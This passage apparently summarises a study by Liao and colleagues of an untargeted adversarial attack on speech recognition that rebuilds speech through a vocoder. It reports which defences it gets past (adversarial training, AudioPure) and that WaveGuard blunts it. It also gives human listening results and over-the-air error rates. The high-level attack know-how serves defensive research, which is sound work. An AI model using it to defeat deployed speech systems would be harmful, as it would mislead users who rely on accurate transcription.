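| PVP Vote | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Adversarial training and AudioPure stopped most of the damage from PGD but had little effect on the new attack's rebuilt speech. The vocoder alone doesn't explain this result, because the error rate was only 6.6% without the attack's main objective. The new attack's advantage nearly disappears with WaveGuard's processing, which also rebuilds or degrades the waveform. Whether WaveGuard would *detect* the attack by comparing transcripts remains untested.

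Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips indistinguishable, and got 5.5% of words wrong when transcribing the altered speech. The attack also worked through a loudspeaker and a phone, where the error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech.

This attack is untargeted, so it doesn't show that rebuilt speech can get a sentence chosen by the attacker past these defences. Liao and colleagues suggest extending adversarial training beyond changes to the waveform. Their attack takes about 10 seconds per utterance, so running it once on 100,000 training utterances would take one graphics card nearly 12 days, and it would have to be rerun as the model changed during training.
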